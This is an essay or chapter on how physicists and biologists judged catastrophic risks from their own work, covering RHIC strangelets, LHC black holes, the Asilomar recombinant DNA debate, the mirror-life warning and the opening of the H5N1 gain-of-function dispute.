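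Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for the Castle Bravo error, since designers who wanted a powerful bomb had no obvious reason to predict a weak one. They left out a reaction that mattered, and the closing lines of the 1946 ignition report had allowed for the same general kind of omission. Castle Bravo is therefore a fair warning about ignition, but only up to a point. The Bravo prediction was a best estimate, so an omission could push the result either way. The ignition report used worst-case assumptions about fusion, and the first bomb was still short of the necessary energy by a factor of 100 million. An error the size of Castle Bravo's, a factor of two to four, would not have changed that conclusion.

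### How a strangelet might destroy the Earth

Half a century later, physicists faced a similar question about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a comment by the physicist Frank Wilczek, who dismissed the idea that RHIC might create black holes. But he added, apparently as an afterthought according to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), that it might produce lumps of matter called strangelets. He called this "a speculative but quite respectable possibility" and a strangelet disaster "not plausible". *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) describes the surge of media inquiries that followed. Brookhaven's director appointed four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

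Ordinary nuclei are made of up and down quarks. A strangelet would also contain strange quarks, which are heavier. Some theorists have suggested that such matter could be more stable than ordinary matter, in which case it might convert nuclei into more of itself. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, described how this might happen. A negatively charged strangelet would attract a positively charged nucleus and absorb it. It could then lose the extra positive charge, become negative again and absorb another nucleus. Once it weighed about 0.3 billionths of a gram, it would sink to the centre of the Earth. There it might keep growing until it had turned the whole planet into a ball about 100 metres in radius.

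According to the revised version of the Brookhaven panel's report, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza and colleagues, a strangelet disaster would require four things. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, very small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, and the collider would have to be able to make them. Their stable form would also have to be negatively charged, because a positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and sit harmlessly in whatever material it landed in. The panel considered each of these unlikely, especially the production of strangelets in such a collider.

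### Evidence from the Moon and the stars

Collisions like those in a collider have long occurred on the Moon, which has no atmosphere to shield it from cosmic rays, the fast nuclei and other particles that arrive from space. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that iron nuclei had hit iron on the Moon's surface about 10<sup>28</sup> times in five billion years, at energies like those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions between gold nuclei in its planned ten years. If such collisions could make dangerous strangelets at any appreciable rate, the Moon would no longer exist.

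Dar and colleagues noticed a weakness in the comparison between RHIC and cosmic rays hitting the Moon. In RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out almost at rest. A strangelet made when a cosmic ray hits the stationary Moon might instead fly off at nearly the speed of light and break up before it could stop, and that alone might explain why the Moon has survived.

To get round this, Dar and colleagues considered collisions in space between two cosmic rays travelling in nearly opposite directions. These could make slow strangelets, which would drift into star-forming gas and later blow up the stars that formed from it. Astronomers see only a few exploding stars per thousand years in a typical galaxy, which limits how often this can happen. Dar and colleagues concluded that RHIC would make at most one dangerous strangelet in 10<sup>19</sup> collisions. At 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>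 collisions a year, the risk was at most 2 in a billion per year, or 2 in 100 million over ten years.

The table gives the main limits, with the number of deaths that each would allow on average in a world of six billion people.

| Evidence | Assumption about the collisions | Highest risk over ten years | Average deaths at that risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron hitting iron is a good substitute for gold hitting gold, and strangelets form at the older accelerator's energy | 2 in 100 billion | 0.12 |
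| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Only very heavy nuclei hitting iron are a good substitute, at the same energy | 2 in a million | 12,000 |
| Moon (Jaffe and colleagues) | Iron hitting iron is a good substitute, but only at RHIC's energy | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |
| Exploding stars (Dar and colleagues) | Slow strangelets survive in space and destroy a star quickly | 2 in 100 million | 120 |

The Moon's survival sets no limit on the risk if only collisions between two very heavy nuclei are counted. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, observed that this case is the most like RHIC, and that the panel mentioned it in its analysis but left it out of its summary. He also looked for ways the limit from exploding stars could fail. A strangelet might last for only a second, long enough to start consuming the Earth but far too short to reach a star. Or it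 might become harmless when it absorbed hydrogen, which is found throughout space, but dangerous when it absorbed the heavier nuclei common on Earth.

Kent also questioned whether positively charged strangelets were safe, because in the Sun gravity would overcome their repulsion. He thought it very unlikely that one would get there, but noted that people launch spacecraft towards the Sun and that probes sometimes carry reused parts of particle detectors.

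### 120 deaths

Kent objected mainly to how the physicists interpreted these numbers. Dar and colleagues concluded that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", in effect dividing one by their upper limit of 2 in a billion on the yearly risk. But if the true risk were at that limit, one disaster would be expected in that time, and the chance that the Earth would be destroyed by the end would be about 63%.

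The Brookhaven panel made a similar slip in the first version of its report. It described the limit from exploding stars as 100 million times lower than safety required. Kent estimated that a risk 100 million times higher would probably destroy the Earth within five years. The panel also wrote of "a comfortable margin of error" when two of its limits were about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 before it refined them.

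Kent himself judged a limit by multiplying it by the number of people who would die. For a limit of 2 in 100 million and a population of six billion, that gives 120 expected deaths. He argued that no government would allow an experiment that the laboratory knew would kill exactly 120 members of the public. A 2-in-100-million chance of killing everyone is at least as bad, on the usual assumption that people prefer to avoid large gambles with lives. The same calculation for Compton's reported limit gives about 7,000 expected deaths, based on the world's population in 1945.

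Alvaro de Rújula, who co-wrote the estimate from exploding stars, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. But Kent was asking whether the limit would be reassuring by itself, without theory, and for that purpose it makes sense to assume the risk is as high as the limit allows. De Rújula's objection would be fair if Kent had been predicting 120 deaths, but Kent said repeatedly that the true risk might be zero.

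The standard Kent proposed is more open to argument. British rules on radioactive waste called for further effort to reduce any risk above a one-in-a-million yearly chance of killing about five people. Scaled up to the world's population, the equivalent limit on the risk of killing everyone is about one in 10<sup>15</sup> per year, and Kent thought that counting future generations could justify a limit of one in 10<sup>22</sup>. None of the bounds on the risk from RHIC comes close to either figure. He conceded that the benefits of physics might justify a higher risk, but argued that the laboratory should then have defended the risk as worth taking instead of calling it negligible. He also wanted acceptable risk limits settled before anyone proposed a particular experiment.

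After Kent objected, the Brookhaven panel removed the reassuring descriptions. In the revised report, the panel said it had not tried to decide what limit would be acceptable and had not attempted a "risk analysis". Kent thought this was an adequate scientific correction, but he understood that the government had approved RHIC partly because of the first version. He knew of no attempt to seek approval again, and in April 2003 Brookhaven's website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

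### The reply from theory

Jaffe and colleagues, who made up the panel, wrote that they did not consider the evidence from cosmic rays, including the Moon's survival, central to the case for safety. They argued that RHIC could cause a disaster only if several separate and well-supported theoretical arguments were all wrong. Finding a way around the cosmic-ray limits would remove one piece of evidence against a disaster, but would not make a disaster more likely. The panel added that a critic can get around any limit by making strange enough assumptions.

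They also pointed out that RHIC's collisions were less unprecedented than they sounded. Creating new kinds of matter depends on how tightly a collision concentrates its energy. Hitting a fast baseball involves more total energy than a RHIC collision, but spreads it over far too large a volume to create new matter. Other machines had already collided individual particles at higher energies, and heavy nuclei at lower ones. Theory suggested that strangelets were more likely to form at the lower energies, where a great many collisions had already occurred without destroying the Earth.

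This is a good argument, and Kent did not dispute it, but it is harder for an outsider to weigh because nobody attached a probability to it. Dar and colleagues at CERN were also less sure of the theory. They wrote that physicists did not understand the forces between quarks well enough to say whether strangelets were stable, and that theory could not settle whether RHIC could make one. They relied instead on a limit based on exploding stars. The Brookhaven panel acknowledged that this limit would disappear if strangelets decayed after a short time. The two groups agreed that RHIC was safe, but each gave a reason to doubt the other's main argument.

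### Black holes at CERN

The fear about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, was that it might create a black hole. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* traces how the case for the collider's safety changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams of theorists showed that under certain assumptions the LHC could. A CERN group answered in 2003 that any black hole would evaporate almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory of Hawking radiation questioned it. CERN then stopped relying on evaporation and commissioned a new study, which the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano published in 2008.

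Giddings and Mangano made an argument in three parts. They first argued that several different theories imply that black holes would evaporate rapidly. If black holes did not evaporate, they would probably keep an electric charge, and charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or other bodies and done visible damage long ago. The third part would matter only if black holes were both stable and neutral. In that case, either they would grow so slowly that the Earth would reach its natural end first, or similar ones made by cosmic rays would have quickly consumed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense dead stars. Astronomers can see that such stars have lasted far too long for that to be true. Ord and colleagues thought this approach much stronger than any single calculation, because each part addresses the possibility that the one before it is wrong.

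The people who assessed the collider's safety were not fully independent of CERN. All five members of the safety group that CERN set up in 2007, including Mangano, came from its theory division. Giddings did not work for CERN but already had approval for a visit there. An astrophysicist, Rainer Plaga, published objections shortly before the machine started, and Giddings and Mangano answered some of them. John Ellis, a CERN theorist who had worked on one of the safety reports, later called the reviews a "foregone conclusion" with no scientific motivation. He added that the community had a right to expect CERN to show that the safety arguments were valid. He may only have meant that the evidence from cosmic rays was overwhelming, but a reviewer who regards the answer as settled is less likely to find a mistake.

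In 2007, a magnet unit that the American laboratory Fermilab had built for the LHC burst during a test. Fermilab's director said his staff were "dumbfounded" to have overlooked a very simple balance of forces, which four engineering reviews had also missed. The episode shows that repeated checking by competent people can leave an elementary error in place, though the magnet had nothing to do with black holes.

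### How likely was a mistake in the argument?

When Ord and colleagues raised a one-in-a-billion estimate to one in a million, the result depended partly on how often arguments fail. To estimate that, they divided the ways of failing into three. Let T mean that the underlying theory is adequate, M that the model built from it is adequate, and C that the calculation is correct. If slips in calculation are independent of the other two, the chance that the whole argument is sound is

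P(A) = P(T) × P(M | T) × P(C)

The error at Castle Bravo was in the model. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete, since nobody in his day knew that radioactivity heats the planet. To estimate how often calculations go wrong, Ord and colleagues used hospital records, which suggest that staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1 to 2% of the time even though lives depend on it. They guessed that physicists do better, making perhaps one error per thousand simple calculations.

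Dar and colleagues derived their limit from exploding stars in about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of containing an error, the argument would have about a 0.3% chance of being wrong. For the total risk to stay near 2 in a billion per year, the chance of disaster given an error would have to be below about one in a million per year. That may well be true, but it would need support from evidence other than the exploding stars.

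In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the case for its safety. People can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so even if colliding nuclei often destroyed planets, the few remaining observers would see an intact Earth. Its survival is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this with a model of when planets form. If disasters were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed rather late. Their corrected limit on the risk was below one in 10<sup>12</sup> per year, which was still reassuring.

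Physicists can object that this reasoning would forbid almost anything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answered that nobody can suggest how a dropped pencil would do that, and that not dropping it looks equally risky, so the risks cancel out. They also applied the formula to their own method. Even if the method has a 90% chance of being wrong, the 10% chance that it is right raises a one-in-a-billion estimate to about one in 10 million.

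The weakest point in Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg's "Probing the Improbable" is the chance of disaster if the safety argument is flawed. They showed that, with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a flaw, this chance would have to be under 0.15% to keep the expected loss from the LHC below 1,000 lives. They thought it overconfident to assume so without a further argument. A physicist could reply that it is obviously far lower, because a mistake in a paper about white dwarfs does not make black holes dangerous. How low it is depends largely on whether the different arguments for safety would fail together. The limits from cosmic rays also rely on theory, as Kent noted, so a mistaken theory could undermine both those limits and the theoretical arguments.

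### Which way did the mistakes lean?

Most of the known mistakes in the collider papers made the machines look safer than the evidence showed. They include the 500 million years, the comfortable margins, the 1999 statement about black holes and the gap that Tegmark and Bostrom found. That pattern suggests bias, but the critics were looking for mistakes of that kind. Kent described himself as playing devil's advocate, and nobody had much reason to search for places where the physicists had been too cautious. Some of the physicists' choices did make their limits weaker than they might have been. Jaffe and colleagues took a low value for the number of very heavy nuclei in cosmic rays, and Dar and colleagues assumed that only collisions between such nuclei could make strangelets.

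The 1946 report was written in secret for other weapons scientists, so it did not have to reassure the public, and it included doubts, at least on its last page. The Brookhaven panel wrote because newspapers were asking whether the lab's collider would destroy the world. This difference in audience could explain why the panel's first report described risk more carelessly than the 1946 report did, although two cases are too few to show it.

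The physicists' assurances have all held. The assurance that atomic bombs would not ignite the atmosphere is well supported, because physicists later measured quantities they had at first had to guess. The absence of a collider disaster is much weaker evidence. Twenty-five years without one rule out only yearly risks above about 12%, and nobody would have survived to record one. The best reason to believe that RHIC was safe is still the theoretical argument, which critics never refuted. However, the government approved the machine partly because of claims about the Moon and the stars that the panel withdrew within a year.

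## What happened when biologists raised the alarm about their own work?

The Brookhaven physicists addressed the risks of their work after newspapers asked about it, but molecular biologists raised the alarm themselves, in 1973 about moving genes between species and in 2024 about a form of life that nobody can yet make. Enough time has passed to compare the 1973 warning with what happened. The accidents the scientists feared have not occurred, but people still disagree about whether they were mistaken, prudent or mainly keeping control of their field.

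### The pause of 1974

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Biologists call DNA combined from different organisms recombinant DNA. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York State, learned of the plan from one of Berg's students and phoned Berg to object. Berg consulted other colleagues and postponed that part of the work.

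*Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes these events and what followed. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, from 1975 to 1981. He was responsible for the resulting safety rules, so he is well informed but not neutral.

In June 1973, Herbert Boyer of the University of California described an enzyme that made it easy to splice DNA from different sources. He was speaking at a Gordon Conference, one of a series of informal research meetings. Two worried researchers asked the chairs, Maxine Singer and Dieter Söll, to schedule a discussion. The next morning, after about half an hour of discussion, the participants still present voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards. Their letter, which *Science* printed in September, warned of new hybrids "with biological activity of unpredictable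 nature".

The Academy asked Berg to take charge. He and six colleagues met for a day in April 1974, and in July they called on scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that can copy itself in a host cell. The group also asked the NIH to draw up rules and proposed an international meeting. *The Asilomar Conference*, Grace's 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that everyone observed the moratorium, including scientists who disagreed with it.

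Some researchers worried about their own fields from the start. Stanley Cohen of Stanford worked on plasmids, small rings of DNA that bacteria can pass to one another. When he learned that no plasmid expert had attended the April meeting, he threatened to publish his own letter. Berg then invited him to sign the committee's statement, and 11 scientists eventually signed it.

### Who went to Asilomar

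The international meeting took place at the Asilomar conference centre in California from 24 to 27 February 1975. Berg chose the final list of guests. About 90 came from the United States and 60 from 12 other countries, including five from the Soviet Union. Nearly all were leading molecular biologists. A few worked for companies such as Merck and General Electric, and one worked at an army research institute. Sixteen journalists attended on condition that they published nothing until the meeting ended.

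Few of the participants had much experience with dangerous germs. Ephraim Anderson, a British bacteriologist who had dealt with epidemics of intestinal infection, asked the members of one working group to raise their hands if they had handled organisms that could cause an epidemic. They admitted they probably all had too little experience. Anderson later called the participants "a bunch of innocents abroad". Philippe Kourilsky of the Pasteur Institute in Paris regretted the absence of ecologists with a global point of view.

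Critics of the whole process were also absent. Science for the People, a group of politically active scientists, sent an open letter arguing that molecular biologists could not regulate the work wisely by themselves. Its signatories wanted the pause to continue until the public had a say. Participants at the conference never formally discussed the letter. Berg had invited one signatory, Jonathan Beckwith, who did not come. Another, Jonathan King, later said that one left-winger among 150 people would have been "a set-up" (Cobb, 2025, *The Curious Incident of Crick in the Night-Time and Other Asilomar Enigmas*).

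### What the organisers left out

The organisers kept biological warfare and the genetic engineering of humans off the agenda. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told the opening session that recombinant DNA was "possibly the most potent technology for biological warfare", but that the meeting was not designed to deal with that question. But the working group on plasmids thought military uses might be the greatest hazard and wanted the conference to call for a treaty against them.

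The organisers left this out of their final statement. Baltimore explained that opinion had split over whether it was a practical question or a philosophical one about the right to free inquiry. Berg proposed a vaguer sentence instead, that some experiments should not be done with the containment then available, and nearly everyone accepted it.

South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025) reports that the organisers justified the exclusion by citing the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. Cobb's account makes that doubtful, at least for Baltimore, who told his fellow organisers shortly after the conference that he had just learned from an arms-control official that the treaty covered new kinds of weapon. Cobb also notes that Matthew Meselson, a molecular biologist who had helped persuade President Nixon to abandon biological weapons, was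 not at Asilomar.

The agreement not to discuss biological weapons looks worse in hindsight, because the Soviet Union had started a weapons programme using recombinant DNA before the conference. The scientists spent their three and a half days on accidents that never happened. It is less clear how much the technique added to the danger of biological weapons. Baltimore told Grace that natural organisms still make more promising weapons than engineered ones.

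The historian Charles Weiner, whom Sundaram quotes, complained that the organisers had turned recombinant DNA into a technical problem with "a technical fix". Baltimore and Berg agree that they kept to scientific questions, but think this helped the conference succeed.

### Three days and a vote

The working groups were willing to restrict their own experiments. The plasmid group, which included Cohen, proposed extensive restrictions on plasmid research. The virus group at first thought that existing guidelines for tumour viruses were enough for most experiments. One member, Andrew Lewis, wrote a minority report on his own, asking researchers to wait until they had safer carriers for the DNA. A day later the group issued a new, unanimous report that accepted the need for such carriers.

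On the second day James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, called for an end to the moratorium, although he had signed the statement that began it. Singer immediately asked him what had changed in six months.

On the third evening, a panel of lawyers told the scientists that the public would insist on a say. One of them, Roger Dworkin, described how injured workers could sue and suggested that the secretary of labor might end up in charge of the rules. At the fiftieth anniversary, another panelist, Alexander Capron, recalled the lawyers' warning that if scientists did not take the lead, "there would be others who would step in" (Michigan Public, 2025). Fredrickson writes that the talks made the scientists more determined to close ranks.

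The organisers worked through that night on a statement that would let most research resume under graded precautions and defer the most dangerous experiments. Berg wanted to avoid formal votes, but the participants pressed for them. Four or five people opposed the statement as a whole, including Watson, Cohen and the geneticist Joshua Lederberg.

The near-unanimous vote is weaker evidence of agreement than it seems. Cohen protested that he could not support wording he had not seen. Anderson voted yes because he had not had time to consider all the issues. Grace reports a claim, based on what Cohen and Boyer said later, that some participants were afraid to vote for what they believed. She adds that the organisers edited the text again after the vote.

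### The fight over legislation

The day after the conference ended, an NIH advisory committee adopted the statement as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The full guidelines followed on 23 June 1976. They combined physical barriers with "biological containment", the use of bacteria so weakened that they should die outside the laboratory. Those bacteria later proved hardier than their designers had believed.

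The scientists had expected Asilomar to calm the public. Time's *Doomsday* reported that it alarmed people instead, because newspapers that had paid little attention to recombinant DNA now printed frightening headlines. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, Harvard and MIT agreed to suspend some of the work while a board of eight citizens studied it. The city council let the research resume in February 1977 under rules only slightly stricter than the NIH's.

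Members of Congress introduced 12 bills to regulate the research in 1977 and 1978. Many researchers at first wanted a federal law. Fields reports in *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill* that in the spring of 1977 they urged Congress to set uniform national rules, after several places had begun considering their own. Harvard supported a House bill with strong federal standards but withdrew its support when an amendment weakened them, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Red Tape and DNA*.

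Senator Edward Kennedy's bill went much further than the researchers wanted. According to Reason's *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, it would have created a national commission to license laboratories, send inspectors and fine scientists up to $10,000 a day for each violation. Six of the commission's 11 members would have come from outside biology. Boundary-work theory predicts that scientists will resist an outside licensing body much like this one, and they did. Scientists and their societies lobbied Congress with evidence that the work was safe, and that autumn Kennedy withdrew his support for the bill.

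The Harvard Crimson's *Gene Envy* (1977), a hostile account, adds that junior academics at Harvard risked their careers if they objected to their senior colleagues' research. The biologist Ursula Goodenough said she dropped out of the controversy because "all of us were feeling very pressured". If many others did the same, the scientists who testified in public were a biased sample of their colleagues. But in *The Recombinant DNA Act*, Burke Zimmerman, who wrote an explanation of a later compromise bill, thought some scientists had misunderstood the legislation and feared that any federal involvement would mean repression. None of the bills became law.

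### Why the rules became looser

The order of events suggests that the campaign against regulation did not prompt the scientific reassessment that took place in the same year, though the campaign may have influenced it later. Fredrickson's *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* dates the start of the revision to January 1977, a month before the first of the 12 bills. He says it was clear within six months of publication that the guidelines needed changing.

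In June 1977, specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, to review what they knew about the laboratory strain of *E. coli* that most researchers used. They concluded that the strain was very unlikely to cause epidemics. Some of the evidence came from results that Anderson and a British colleague had already presented at Asilomar, which suggested that the strain was unlikely to pass plasmids to other gut bacteria.

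The NIH also wanted to test the danger directly. Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin planned to put DNA from a mouse tumour virus into bacteria and see whether the bacteria infected mice. In May 1977 opponents went to court to stop the experiment, even though its results might have proved them right. The court ruled for the government in March 1978. The researchers reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the viral DNA were far less infectious than the virus.

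New guidelines that took effect on 2 January 1979 exempted many experiments and reduced the precautions for others. In 1980 and 1981, some of the Asilomar organisers supported proposals to make the remaining rules voluntary or to abolish the NIH committee, which they had helped bring about.

### Was the danger exaggerated?

By February 1975, Watson thought the dangers were too small to justify the pause in experiments, and as far as accidents are concerned he was right. Grace concludes that the dangers were close to non-existent, but her verdict rests mostly on knowledge that scientists gained after Watson asked for the pause to end. The early results on the laboratory strain were reassuring about bacteria swapping plasmids, but they could not show what would happen if gut bacteria carried genes from a tumour virus.

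Watson had not always taken safety lightly. At an earlier meeting on tumour viruses, in January 1973, a Yale scientist suggested that five or ten deaths might be acceptable for the sake of progress against cancer. Watson rejected this, partly because the dead might be people who had nothing to do with the research. He was also worried about the cost of precautions, and in the same remarks he demanded that the National Cancer Institute either pay for safety measures or declare the viruses harmless.

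Berg defended the decision to pause in a March 1977 television interview, saying that "in that time and place it was the right thing to do", but he did not know whether he would do it again, according to Distillations. LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the NIH committee, defended it more strongly in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir. He argued that scientists in 1973 or 1975 had no firm basis for estimating the harm, and that the precautions delayed research by two or three years at most.

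Grace also leans towards this view. She found no strong argument for safety that the scientists should have noticed and no strong evidence that they had come close to disaster. Most of the relevant scientists thought the concern worth acting on, so she tentatively supposes that they were right. That inference is weak because it uses the scientists' own judgement as evidence that their judgement was sound.

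Fredrickson conceded that the guidelines had especially lacked advice from infectious disease specialists, who better understood how unlikely the laboratory strain was to cause an epidemic. Caution was reasonable given what molecular biologists knew, but a conference with more of these specialists might have set lighter rules for some experiments without waiting two years.

It is unclear whether the rules would have been enough in a real emergency. Grace imagines organisms escaping about once a month and precautions that halve the chance of an outbreak. The precautions would halve the harm from an organism that causes a brief stomach ache, but would delay the catastrophe by only about a month if the organism could destroy civilisation.

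### Did scientists want to keep control?

Susan Wright, a historian of science, put more weight on power than on the state of the evidence. The publisher's summary of her book *Molecular Politics* describes interest groups competing for control of a valuable new technology. Benjamin Hurlbut made a related argument in *Taking responsibility* (2025), written for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary. He argued that Asilomar's real legacy is its model of scientific self-regulation rather than any of its rules. In that model, scientists secure public trust by governing themselves.

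The dates fit this reading better for 1975 and 1977 than for 1973. When the Gordon Conference voted to publish its letter, the first of the 12 federal bills was more than three years away. Scientists who only wanted to be left alone could have kept quiet. Fredrickson even thought the scientists had endangered their freedom by restricting themselves. They had some reason to fear politicians, since the government had begun to ban certain kinds of medical research in the early 1970s. But nothing in the record of the 1973 vote suggests that this fear prompted it.

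By the last night of Asilomar, the scientists plainly wanted to keep control of their own work. The lawyers had frightened them, and Baltimore had told them on the first day that if they could not agree, there was nobody else to turn to. Grace reports that the organisers refused to publish one working group's dissent at length. The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky suspected the organisers feared that visible disagreement would invite others to take over. The campaign of 1977 fits the same motive, since the scientists wanted federal law when it promised to protect them from local councils but opposed it when it would have put outsiders in charge.

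No single motive explains what the scientists did over the whole decade. They probably spoke up out of concern about safety, but concern about control explains much of how they ran the conference and what they did afterwards.

The argument has continued at each anniversary because people keep citing Asilomar as a model. Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy* called the idealised version "Asilomar-in-memory" and urged those debating gene editing not to copy it. Luis Campos, a historian who helped organise the anniversary meeting of February 2025, called the original a "mythical sort of event", though he also heard many of its discussions repeated. Cobb noted that most molecular biologists of the 1970s took no part in the debate. Asilomar is therefore a poor guide to what the rest of the field believed, because it shows only what an invited group of leading scientists was willing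 to say.

### Other people's experiments

Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed that scientists who agreed recombinant DNA might be dangerous tended to exempt their own experiments. Pollack, who had made the first complaint to Berg, described a "shade" that comes down over the eyes, and said he would probably have explained away his worries if they had threatened his own work.

Niels Jerne, a Danish immunologist whom Berg invited to join the organisers, told a magazine in August 1974 that his laboratory's plan to put human antibody genes into a bacterium would be "entirely harmless". The moratorium had begun a few weeks earlier. In the same interview, Jerne called for knowledgeable people to decide whether the technique needed limits.

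Each scientist may have known more about his own experiment, and since nearly all the experiments proved safe, these exceptions were mostly correct. Grace doubts that this is the whole explanation, because well-informed colleagues could have resolved such differences by talking. Whatever its cause, the pattern means a community can overstate a danger while each member plays down their own contribution to it. A researcher may give very different answers when asked about the field than when asked about their own next experiment.

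### The warning about mirror life

Many biological molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right gloves. All known life builds its DNA from "right-handed" units and its proteins from "left-handed" ones. A mirror organism would reverse both. Evolution could not produce one from existing life, because all these molecules would have to change at once, but scientists might eventually build one.

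In *Confronting risks of mirror life*, published in *Science* in December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 colleagues argued that nobody should make mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise many germs by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to notice or attack mirror bacteria. The viruses that infect ordinary bacteria could not infect mirror ones, and many other predators might be unable to eat them. The scientists could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans. They thought that no countermeasure could reverse such a spread around the world.

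A 300-page technical report accompanied the article. Its authors warned that mirror organisms could drive vulnerable species to extinction, according to McCarty and Moorhouse's *The Dangers of Mirrored Life*. Two of the scientists wrote in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life* that such organisms might be possible within 10 to 30 years. Their co-authors included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies.

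The group's membership makes its warning more credible. It included immunologists, ecologists and specialists in plant and animal disease, who were scarce at Asilomar. Most members had begun as sceptics. Some had worked for years towards the long-term goal of making mirror bacteria, so the warning went against their own interests, although the article does not say how many had done so. But the list of 38 names is subject to a selection effect, since anyone who remained unconvinced had no reason to sign.

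### Reasons for doubt

To cause the feared harm, a mirror bacterium would have to be built, escape, find enough food, evade the defences of many different species and keep spreading. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and do not estimate the probability of that harm.

During the recombinant DNA debate of the 1970s, the microbiologist Bernard Davis argued that engineered bacteria would compete badly with natural ones and so posed no threat to the public. Someone could make the same argument about mirror bacteria, because much of the food around them would have the wrong handedness. The biologists who raised the alarm about mirror bacteria accept that this is a disadvantage, but think that freedom from predators might outweigh it. Natural selection has never tested an organism like this, so the weakness of earlier laboratory strains is weaker evidence about mirror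 bacteria than it was about engineered *E. coli*.

Experiments can settle only part of the question about mirror life. In the 1970s, the NIH could put viral DNA into bacteria and observe the effects on mice. The equivalent test for mirror life would require making a mirror organism, which the biologists who raised the alarm want nobody to do. They suggest studying how immune systems respond to isolated mirror molecules, which could weaken or strengthen one important step in the argument without creating anything alive.

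Adamala and colleagues want the ban to stand unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous. This puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to proceed. The objection that such a rule would forbid almost anything is weaker here, because they expect mirror bacteria to offer few benefits that scientists could not get in other ways. It would have been much stronger against a permanent ban on recombinant DNA research, because that research led to a great deal of new knowledge.

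The authors asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and asked funders to say they would not pay for it. They also proposed controls on some of the technologies that would make such bacteria possible. They invited other experts to challenge their analysis and planned discussions from 2025 onwards, with hosts including the Institut Pasteur in Paris, the University of Manchester and the National University of Singapore. An article in *Science* is not binding, so its effect depends on what funders and governments do. Berg's committee had an easier task in 1974, because the NIH and a few other bodies paid for most of the relevant American research.

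### What the warnings cost

The scientists who called for the pause in 1974 gave up experiments that they or their close colleagues could already do, in a field where being first mattered a great deal. Roy Curtiss, a bacterial geneticist in Alabama, stopped work already under way and sent colleagues a 16-page memorandum arguing for even tighter limits in some areas. Still, the sacrifice was limited. Berg had already postponed the experiment that started the controversy, and the pause lasted only about seven months. The committee also kept its list of deferred experiments short, partly so that others would accept it.

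The larger burdens came later, and few people seem to have foreseen them. They included years of hearings, two lawsuits against the NIH and the threat of a federal licensing commission. But Berg believed that scientists' openness had also won them public trust, which they would have lost if someone else had exposed the problem.

Most of the mirror-life authors gave up less in the short term. Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet, so no laboratory had to stop an experiment that was about to produce one. The authors also recommended no new restrictions on most research into mirror molecules, which may lead to useful drugs. The J. Craig Venter Institute's *Risks of mirror bacteria* states that the institute and its staff received no funding for their part in the work, which removes funding as a possible motive but was not a sacrifice. The researchers who had hoped to create mirror life gave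 up more, since they were asking for their goal to be forbidden indefinitely.

Judged by sacrifice alone, the 1974 warning is the stronger evidence that the scientists who issued it meant what they said. It is also the one whose feared accidents never happened, and scientists who sincerely believe in a danger can still overestimate it.

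## Why did influenza researchers and their critics differ more than a million-fold?

Unlike the biologists who warned about mirror life, both sides in the dispute over laboratory-modified bird flu published a probability of disaster. Their figures for a year's work in a single laboratory differ by a factor of about 40 million. Most of that gap comes from four numbers that are based largely on judgement.

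### The 2011 experiments

In 2011 Ron Fouchier's team at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted papers on H5N1, a bird flu virus that had killed about 60% of people with confirmed infections. H5N1 does not spread easily among people, and the teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so. Both produced versions that passed through the air between ferrets, which *Gain-of-Function Research* (Selgelid 2016) describes as the best model for human influenza. Experiments that make a germ more transmissible or more harmful are now usually called gain-of-function research.

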